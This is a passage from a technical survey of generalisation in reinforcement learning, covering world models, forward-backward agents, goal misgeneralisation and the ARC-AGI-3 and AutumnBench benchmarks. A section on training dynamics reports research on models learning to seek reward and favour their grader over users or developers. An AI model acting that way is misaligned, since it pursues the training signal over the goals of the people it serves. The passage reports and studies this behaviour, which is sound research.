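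For images, the paper trains an encoder to hide which environment an image came from. A second network is trained to identify the environment from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Röder and colleagues' encoder is instead meant to preserve information about the environment. Hiding this information makes sense if only the wallpaper changes, but when the surface may be rubber or ice, it could remove what the robot needs to choose its push.

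The researchers trained this encoder on a simulated cheetah with two background colours. On two new colours, it predicted the cheetah's movements better than a model trained on pooled data. The same method did poorly when trained on only one colour, because nothing in a single environment shows which features will stay the same. In another test, an agent learned to swing up a pole while also observing misleading copies of the state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. When the copies were multiplied by 3, its performance dropped far less than that of a standard agent trained on both environments.

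Two or three training environments were enough here, compared with thousands of levels in Procgen. But each task had a single, clearly defined distraction added, whereas a new Procgen level changes many things at once.

### A world model in another room

A learned model can fail even when an agent's actions work as before. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, distinguish *behavioural context*, such as the effects of actions, from *physical context*, such as the location and layout of a room. They changed only the physical context, keeping the behavioural context and the reward rule fixed. This should be the easiest case for reusing a world model, since the agent has no new rules to learn.

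Their agent moves around a grid of four rooms. It can turn left, turn right or step forward, and it stays put if an obstacle blocks it. The researchers trained each model in one room for 100,000 steps and tested it in the other three without further learning. They compared two algorithms, with six training runs for each combination of algorithm and observation. Dyna-Q predicts the next observation directly, while TD-MPC learns its own internal representation and predicts how that will change.

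They also varied what the agent observes:

| Observation | Contents | Prediction in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates on the whole map, and direction | Clearly worse, especially far outside the training coordinates |
| Distance | Distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions, and direction | Much more stable |
| Combined | All of the above | In between |

Both algorithms showed the same pattern. Mesbah and Wu compared the prediction error for every state and action in the new room with the average error in the training room, using a logarithmic scale on which 1 means ten times the training average.

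The rooms differ in both location and layout, so the researchers also tested each change separately. First, they moved the training room 26 or 39 cells along the map without changing anything inside it. Models that used position became less accurate the further the room moved, while models that used distances remained much more stable. In another test, the researchers kept the room in place and rearranged its obstacles. As expected, models that used position made errors around the new obstacles, because coordinates do not indicate where an obstacle has moved.

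The moved room is the clearest evidence that the representation limits reuse. A step forward has the same effect as before, but the agent's coordinates are new. The training room covers only a twelfth of the coordinate scale in each direction, so the network has to extrapolate. Distances to the walls, however, have the same values in both places, so a model that uses them receives inputs like those it was trained on.

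The λ theory does not cover this kind of failure. Even when two environments have identical transition probabilities at every state, so that λ is zero, a network can predict badly in states absent from its training data. The guarantee of Mutti and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming a sampling oracle. In practice, an agent can lose reward because the environments differ or because its model does not generalise to new states, and a large error alone does not show which is the cause.

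Mesbah and Wu also checked whether TD-MPC's internal representation removed the dependence on location. They trained simple classifiers and regressions to predict the agent's direction and its position within the room from this representation, then applied them unchanged in other rooms. These predictors did not always transfer, and the largest failures occurred when the room moved and the representation came from map coordinates.

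Training in one room makes the problem especially hard because the walls always stand at the same coordinates, so a model can predict collisions perfectly by memorising where they happen. The cheetah with a single background colour posed the same difficulty. Training in several rooms might lead a model to rely on distances instead, at least when it observes both distances and coordinates, but Mesbah and Wu did not vary the number of training rooms. They describe the distance observation as an optimistic reference because they designed it to be less sensitive to movement across the map. A robot's camera is more likely to mix useful and misleading information, as the combined observation does.

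Mesbah and Wu report only prediction errors, so their results do not show how much reward the agents would lose. They plan to test changes in the effects of actions and newer world models, including DreamerV3.

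## Experiments on unseen reward functions

Most of those experiments tested an agent in a new environment with the same goal. Systematic generalisation also requires an agent to handle reward functions that it receives only after training. An agent with the right transition probabilities can plan for any reward, but planning with a neural network means simulating many possible futures each time. Several methods do this computation during training instead. They learn how often each course of action leads to each outcome, so a new reward function only has to assign a value to each outcome.

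### Counting outcomes before knowing their worth

André Barreto and colleagues introduced *successor features* in 2017. A short list of numbers φ(s), the features, describes each state. The successor features of a policy π are the features the agent can expect to collect after taking action a in state s:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁ is the state that follows the action, and γ is the discount factor. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w·φ(s), then the value of the action is the same weighted sum of the successor features:

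Q^π(s, a) = w·ψ^π(s, a)

Suppose the robot is in cell 0 on the rubber floor, with a parcel in cell 1 and the charger in cell 2. One feature is 1 at the parcel and the other is 1 at the charger. With a horizon of 2, only the first push matters:

| First push | Expected visits to the parcel | Expected visits to the charger | Value if only the charger pays 1 | Value if the parcel pays 1 and the charger 0.5 |
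|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The robot learns the expected visits once. It can then calculate the value of both pushes for any rewards at the parcel and the charger, without simulating anything. However, these two features cannot express a reward for reaching cell 3.

In longer episodes, the robot's visits also depend on its later actions, and a new reward usually calls for a new policy. Barreto and colleagues' agent stores the successor features of several policies. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value for the new reward under any of those policies. This does at least as well on the new reward as every stored policy, but it can do worse than the best possible policy.

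### One policy for every reward

The *forward-backward representation*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, replaces the stored collection with a continuous range of policies. A vector z of d numbers represents both a reward function and the best policy for it. Researchers call such agents *behavioural foundation models*.

The method trains two networks, a forward one, F(s, a, z), and a backward one, B(s′). Together they predict how often policy z will visit state s′ after action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

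visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which s′ appears. Training uses recorded transitions without rewards. The visits predicted from one step should equal one visit to the state that comes next, plus γ times the visits predicted from there. The networks learn by reducing the mismatch for many random choices of z.

When a reward function arrives, the agent turns it into a policy in two steps:

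1. It averages r(s)B(s) over the recorded states. The result is z.
2. In each state, it takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z.

That product is the predicted total reward, because it multiplies the predicted visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the predictions are exact for every z and every policy follows the second rule, then the agent acts optimally for any bounded reward.

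The agent avoids planning at test time, but it still has to learn the dynamics. The exact visit counts that follow each state and action under a single known policy determine every transition probability. This fits the conclusion of Richens and colleagues that an agent cannot become generally competent without learning a model of its environment.

The size of d limits which rewards the agent can tell apart. If d equals the number of states, B can give every state its own coordinate, and z is a list of the rewards. In an environment with 1,000 states and 100 features, many different reward functions produce the same z. For example, suppose B assigns the same vector to cells 2 and 3, which are equally common in the data. The robot computes the same z for a charger in cell 2 as for one in cell 3, so it makes the same first push for both. On ice, it needs a gentle push for the first charger and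 a hard one for the second, so it earns at most 0.1 with one of them instead of 0.9.

The loss is smaller when the features can nearly express the reward. An agent that acts optimally for a substitute reward within η of the true one in every state loses at most 2ηH over an episode of H steps, or 1 when η = 0.05 and H = 10. This bound grows linearly with H, whereas the loss from wrong dynamics can grow with H².

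### Learning features by predicting the next state

The choice of features is therefore central, and researchers have devised elaborate ways to learn them. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simpler method would be enough in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their method, RLDP, trains an encoder so that the features of the current state, together with the action, predict the features of the next state.

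An encoder that outputs zeros for every state satisfies this objective perfectly but is useless. Standard precautions prevent a complete collapse, but Jajoo and colleagues found that the features of different states still grew more alike during training, which narrows the range of rewards the features can express. RLDP adds a penalty that pushes the average of φφᵀ over the data towards the identity matrix, which keeps the features from duplicating one another. The method then freezes the encoder and learns successor features and policies on top of it.

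The first test used a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a point moving through a maze-like plane, with four reward functions each. All methods learned 512 features from the records of an exploring agent. The second used six narrower sets of records, mostly from partly trained agents. FB in the table is the forward-backward representation, PSM learns features that predict the visits of a fixed set of policies, and HILP learns features whose distances reflect the number of steps between states. The averages over tasks are:

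| Method | Exploratory data, out of 1,000 | Narrow data, where 100 is about expert level |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained features | 170 | Not tested |
| FB | 576 | 49 |
| PSM | 580 | 46 |
| HILP | Not tested | 64 |
| RLDP | 586 | 74 |

With exploratory data, the three trained methods perform about equally on average. They differ far more on single tasks: for the walker's flip, FB scored 977 and RLDP 493. The case for RLDP is clearer with narrow data, where it had the highest average on five of the six tasks, although its lead over HILP was statistically significant on only three. FB and PSM learn their features by evaluating policies, which may choose actions missing from the data, while RLDP's features depend only on recorded transitions.

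Jajoo and colleagues tested RLDP on a harder problem, a humanoid with 69 controls, using 45 reward functions. They compared it with a model that had learned its features during live practice. RLDP scored higher than that model on several arm-raising tasks, but it scored 98 to the other model's 199 for sitting on the ground, and 8 to 199 for one kind of spin. So next-state prediction can supply features as good as those of more complex methods, but none of the methods comes close to handling every reward.

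### Goals that no reward function expresses

Some goals are not sums of rewards. Suppose a robot has one state and two actions and should use both equally often. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always takes it. If the rewards are equal, an even split is no better than any other policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the standard method can miss the best policy. A *general utility* is any differentiable function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there.

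Bagatella and colleagues' method, Soft FB, adds a bonus for random behaviour, weighted by the length of the vector z. A length of zero gives a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, while a length close to 1 gives a nearly deterministic one. They prove that, with exact training and enough features, for any general utility some z gives a policy as close as desired to the best one. There is no formula for finding this z, so in their first experiments the agent draws 1,024 vectors, predicts the visits each would produce, and keeps the best.

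One experiment compared Soft FB with the standard method in a simple world where the first action fixes the agent's position for the rest of the episode. With a separate generative model to predict visits, both methods scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. On exploring as widely as possible, Soft FB scored 0.90 and the standard method 0.37. Without that model, Soft FB scored only 0.49, so much of the gain depends on accurate predictions of visits. On the simulated bodies, Soft FB matched the standard method on ordinary rewards once the bonus was small. Systematic generalisation, as given in Definition 1, requires only ordinary rewards, so general utilities such as wide exploration go beyond it.

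### When the dynamics change as well

All of these agents learned and acted in the same environment. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) examines training on unlabelled records from several environments. In one demonstration, the doors of a small grid world moved between episodes and the agent saw only its coordinates. After training on a single layout, most randomly drawn policy vectors favoured the same action at a chosen spot. After training on a mixture of layouts, they favoured different actions, and the resulting policy suited none of the layouts. Bobrin and colleagues call this *interference*.

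The robot on rubber and ice would have the same problem. If it trained on an equal mixture of records from both floors, it would learn their average and make the same mistake on ice as a planner with the average model. In longer episodes, the networks link transitions from different layouts, so they represent a wall that stands in half of the layouts as one that lets the robot through half the time.

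Bobrin and colleagues support the argument with a bound on the agent's average loss in value:

loss ≤ 3R/(1−γ) × (ε_k + Δ)

R is the largest reward, ε_k is the error that remains with the best possible F and B for k environments, and Δ is the error from imperfect training. Adding an environment can raise ε_k but never lower it. However, these terms only give an upper bound on the loss, and a higher bound does not prove a higher loss. Adding environments can also reduce Δ by providing more data. The evidence that interference actually harms performance comes from the experiments.

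Their first remedy, Belief-FB, adds an encoder that summarises the dynamics in a vector h, using a set of transitions regardless of their order. The encoder is trained so that h helps predict the next state. The forward network takes h as an extra input, while the backward network is shared across all environments.

Rotation-FB also samples z near the direction of h during training, whereas the standard method samples it uniformly from all directions. Policies for different dynamics therefore cluster in different regions. In a second theorem, the bound depends on the number of environments in the largest cluster instead of the total number. The theorem assumes that each cluster has its own parameters, but the networks in the experiments share parameters across clusters.

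Bobrin and colleagues call the method zero-shot because the agent does no further learning at test time. But it first receives a record of random movements in the new environment, which is test-time interaction in the sense used here. The scores in unseen environments were:

| Method | Four rooms with new walls and doors | New mazes | Ant in new wind directions | Robot scene with lower friction |
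|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| FB with a label for each training environment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| HILP | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

Bobrin and colleagues report a gain of up to twofold, but in the four rooms Rotation-FB scored three times as much as HILP, the best of the older methods, and on the ant about 1.6 times as much. The most informative comparison is with the labelled version, which did better than every other method in the training environments, scoring 0.90 in the four rooms, but was almost useless in new ones. The encoder can relate an unfamiliar wind or layout to those it has seen, while a label only identifies an environment and doesn't describe it.

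Performance was poor when the encoder read less than one full episode of 100 steps, and reading more than that brought no further benefit. More training layouts helped up to about 25, but Rotation-FB still scored lower in new four-room layouts (0.61) than in familiar ones (0.85). Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that random movement may never reach the places that distinguish one complex environment from another. Mutti and Tamar's strategy seeks out such places, but it needs a list of candidate environments.

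These tests vary the dynamics much more than the reward. The ant always has to run forwards, and the agent in the four rooms has three possible goals. The agents trained without rewards, so every goal was new to them. But a few conventional goals are a small sample of the rewards that Definition 1 covers.

### Policies that have absorbed a goal

A planner and a forward-backward agent both receive the reward function as an input, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses rewards only during training, to shape its policy. Afterwards it pursues whatever goal it learned in training. In a new environment it can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as *goal misgeneralisation*.

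The classic demonstration used CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made this failure less common.

In the original levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two goals. The diversity assumption of Mutti and colleagues addresses the same problem for dynamics. A planner with a reward function for the coin would go wherever the coin was, if its model represented the coin. A forward-backward agent is less certain to do so, because it may have to compute z from a sample of states with known rewards. If the coin is at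 the far right in all of them, z may represent that location instead of the coin.

More varied training can help, but it also affects which strategies the agent learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine one such trait, reasoning about how to obtain reward, and hypothesises that more diverse training makes this reasoning more likely to emerge.

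A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.1. After 100 rounds in one environment, a habit that works only there and a strategy that works everywhere have both grown about 13,800-fold. If the 100 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each local habit succeeds in only ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold, while the general strategy still grows 13,800-fold. The general strategy can therefore end up with more weight than any local habit, even if it started with thousands of times less. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, in which the less likely reward-seeking is before training, the more diverse the training must be for it to take over.

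Running to the right is also a general strategy in CoinRun, so varying only the obstacles would favour it as much as getting the coin. Training has to vary the features that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes. An agent that works out what earns reward and pursues it might do well under Definition 1, where the given reward is correct by definition. In practice, a designer can specify the wrong reward, and such an agent would still pursue it.

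Researchers have begun to measure these pressures in language models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) predicts how much a trait will change from the covariance between how strongly an answer shows the trait and the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers show the trait, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, and the share of answers showing the trait rises by that amount, from 0.5 to 0.6.

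Evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

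## Tests of general-purpose AI models in newly made environments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training environments themselves, so they knew how each test environment differed from them. Outsiders cannot know this about a general-purpose AI model, because its developer rarely publishes everything it trained on. Some researchers therefore invent environments, hoping that no model has trained on anything like them. Two of these tests, AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3, put a model in small grid worlds whose rules it has to work out.

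### Exploring first, answering later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a protocol called WorldTest, which has two phases. In the first, the agent explores an environment without any reward. It can return to the starting state whenever it likes and decides for itself when to stop. In the second, it receives an explicit objective and acts in an environment derived from the first. In symbols,

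τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

where M is the environment the agent explored, ξ fixes the details of the test, M′ is the derived environment, R is the objective and H is the number of steps. M′ can differ from M in its dynamics, in what the agent observes or in the available actions. Before it explores, the agent learns which type of test will follow, but not ξ, so it cannot prepare for one particular goal.

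The first phase resembles the reward-free exploration that Jin and colleagues studied, and the protocol would allow a test that combines new dynamics with a new reward. AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues built on this protocol, doesn't go that far. It has 43 environments, most of them grids of 16 by 16 cells, with subjects such as plant growth, sandcastles and the game of Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different outcomes. The agent can press four arrow keys, click on a cell or wait. Each environment comes with three tasks, for a total of 129:

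| Task | What the agent has to do | Do the dynamics change? | Score from random play | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watch a partly hidden recording and choose the missing part of the last frame from six options | No | 17% | 44.2% |
| Planning | Bring part of the grid into a target pattern, without resets | No | 40% | 55.8% |
| Change detection | Play while one rule changes, then identify the first frame that shows the change | Yes | At least 16% | 19.8% |

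The planning task tests whether an agent can pursue a new goal in an environment it has already explored. Only the change detection task alters the dynamics, and it requires the agent to notice the change but not to act well afterwards. None of the tasks therefore matches Definition 1, which requires good behaviour in an environment the agent has never explored.

The random-play figure for planning comes from a random player that Warrier and colleagues gave up to 1,000 steps per task. The figure for change detection follows from their scoring rule. An answer that is too early scores 0, and a late answer scores less the later it is, but never below about 0.2. Random play triggers the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time, so a player that pressed keys at random for 1,000 steps and then picked the last frame would score at least 0.16.

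Warrier and colleagues first tested five models from 2025, and the best, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Random play would average about 24% over the three tasks, though with more steps than a model might choose to take. Claude Opus 4.6, tested later, scored 39.9%, but it did hardly better than random play on change detection.

People scored 90.2%, based on 517 participants recruited online. Twenty people attempted each task, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores to discount participants who made little effort. On a task scored either 0 or 1, people therefore get full marks if at least five of the twenty succeed. Each model had a single attempt. The gap between models and people is real, but using the 80th percentile makes it look larger than a comparison with the average participant would.

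### Why the models fell behind people

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how the models explored. Resetting an environment lets an agent try two actions from the same state and compare the results, while waiting shows what happens without any action. By the paper's count of distinct actions, resets and waiting made up about a quarter of what people did and less than 7% of what any of the first five models did. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people often repeated much of their previous action sequence, as an experimenter would to isolate the effect of one change.

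The models were also slow to revise rules they had inferred while exploring. In masked-frame prediction, they sometimes applied a rule even after identifying that the recording contradicted it.

The second explanation seems to account for more of the gap. The researchers measured the share of each environment's rules that came into play while an agent explored. It averaged 92.5% for people and 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so this model saw most of the rules at work and still did poorly. Each model scored somewhat higher in environments where it had triggered more of the rules. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that resets cause better performance. Showing this would require an experiment that varies how often agents can reset.

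One comparison program had the exact code of every environment but still did worse than people on all three tasks. For planning, it searched at most ten steps ahead. For change detection, it pressed random keys and looked for the first difference between the original and altered versions. The theory of Mutti and colleagues assumes an exact planner, so it doesn't account for failures caused by imperfect planning.

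### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent even less information. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI reasoning contests, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 games, each played on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The agent receives no instructions or stated goal, so it has to discover how each game works and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine new mechanics with what the agent learned earlier.

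The designers took several precautions against familiar solutions. The games contain no text, numbers or recognisable symbols. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They also required random play to solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are *semi-private*, for testing commercial models through their developers' servers, and the other 55 are for the Foundation's contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics.

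The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, including those it spends exploring. For each completed level, it is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. If people need 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%. The Foundation stops a run after five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

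Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish, so its statement that people can solve every game does not mean that most people can. The value of h is also based only on people who completed the level, so it is a more demanding standard than the average player's performance.

### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March, the best model scored 0.50%. A model would earn about that much by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 semi-private games and completing nothing else. The table shows later results on the same hidden games. The *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model can keep between moves.

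| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

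The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% here, was the newest model that Warrier and colleagues tested on AutumnBench, so its score of 39.9% there is a poor guide to what current models could do on that benchmark.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why the spring models failed, using 160 recordings of games and the models' reasoning. Most often, the models made a correct observation but never built it into a correct understanding of the whole game. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0.

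The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. Completing a level could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. This belief was good enough for the first level, but the model kept a version of it on the second, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, and never recovered. Agents that learned Procgen levels in a fixed order similarly did well on the levels they knew without learning the game.

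GPT-6 Astra had these difficulties to a lesser degree. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its provider's memory features, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected that AI models might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people.

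The score does not include the computation behind each action, and a model can consider thousands of possible moves before it makes one. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The theorems on sample complexity also do not account for computing time.

### A model of the game in writing

GPT-6 Astra's notes show part of the model it had formed. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its unfinished plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another lists, in order, three changes to the lengths of two mechanisms. Earlier models also kept notes, but ARC Prize found these more precise and denser with information.

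In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra could also write and run code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program that found routes, then added the rules of combat and the patrols' movements. It also wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened in the game. The spring models often missed this step and kept a theory after the game had contradicted it.

Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent. Here an observer can read part of that model directly in the agent's notes. The notes probably influence the agent's behaviour, because in the standard harness they are what it carries from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not test this more directly by altering the notes to see whether the agent's actions would change.

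### What the harness contributes

The two harnesses present the same games and differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to make them fit. With these features, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the best score at the highest reasoning setting.

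The model scored 96.7% at the setting with no extra reasoning, so it probably had little difficulty working out the rules. Its lower scores in the standard harness are therefore at least partly due to losing what it had already worked out. Notes can replace the full history without loss only if they contain everything that matters for later decisions, and the agent has to judge what will matter before it fully understands the game.

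ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness is the same for every provider's model, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. The other harness lets a model use the features its developer designed for long tasks. Its score is more informative about whether a model can learn the rules of a new environment.

Better memory explains only part of the progress since spring. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same kind of features on GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, the model completed all six levels of the game with the container and paint, where no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first. But it had previously scored 7.78% on the semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones. Tripling either score gives at most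 about 40%, so GPT-6 Astra must have improved in other ways as well.

A harness can also supply a strategy. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against its past observations and uses it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% with Schema. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game with a score below 80, and the researchers kept the better result. These were public games, which are easier and which harness designers can study.

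Success on known games may not carry over to new ones. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three games, then tried the harnesses on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. An entrant in the Foundation's contest also found that results on public games did not reliably predict the score on hidden ones.

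A simple design did well in that contest, where entries must run without an internet connection. ARC Prize awarded the first interim prize to Tufa Labs, whose agent used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The agent played by writing and running short Python programs, and discarded its oldest messages as it went. The team found that hand-made tools reduced the model's performance. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs had reached 72.56% by the end of the contest in December. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the first prize for papers. They give a model a complete record of its observations and actions and let it search the record with code.

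### Fast learning and zero-shot transfer

These agents all interact with the test environment before they succeed, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly an agent learns a new environment. This is closer to minimising regret than to the zero-shot problem in Definition 1. It is harder than the zero-shot problem in one respect, because the agent has to infer the goal instead of receiving a reward function.

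Each game allows some transfer between levels. Someone who has learned the rules on the first level can apply them to a new layout on the second, and the score gives later levels more weight. But later levels also introduce new mechanics, and the score does not separate the actions an agent uses to explore from those it uses to carry out a plan. A high score could therefore come from reusing a learned model or from learning quickly again on each level.

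The games are also deterministic, so one attempt shows what an action does in a given state, and one unexpected result refutes a wrong rule. Learning is slower when outcomes are random. For example, a robot might have to tell carpet from tiles when a gentle push makes it move fast with probability 0.5 on one and 0.7 on the other. It would need about 60 pushes to be right 95% of the time. ARC Prize acknowledges that the fixed rules and goals of ARC-AGI-3 do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not regard beating the benchmark as proof of general intelligence.

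Prior knowledge probably explains much of the models' speed. If an agent already has a good list of possible rules and each action eliminates half of them, 20 actions reduce a million possibilities to one. Mutti and Tamar's tree of environments allows a similarly fast search. For an AI model, the list would come from training, and the games' designers cannot tell how closely that training resembled their tests.

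The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have been trained on tasks much like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. For instance, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used those benchmarks' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention it. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 make memorising answers much harder, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. High scores from that model would be comparable to those of the Procgen agents that did well on new levels after training on 10,000 others. If a model had not trained on similar games, the same scores would be evidence of much broader generalisation. The published results do not distinguish between these possibilities.
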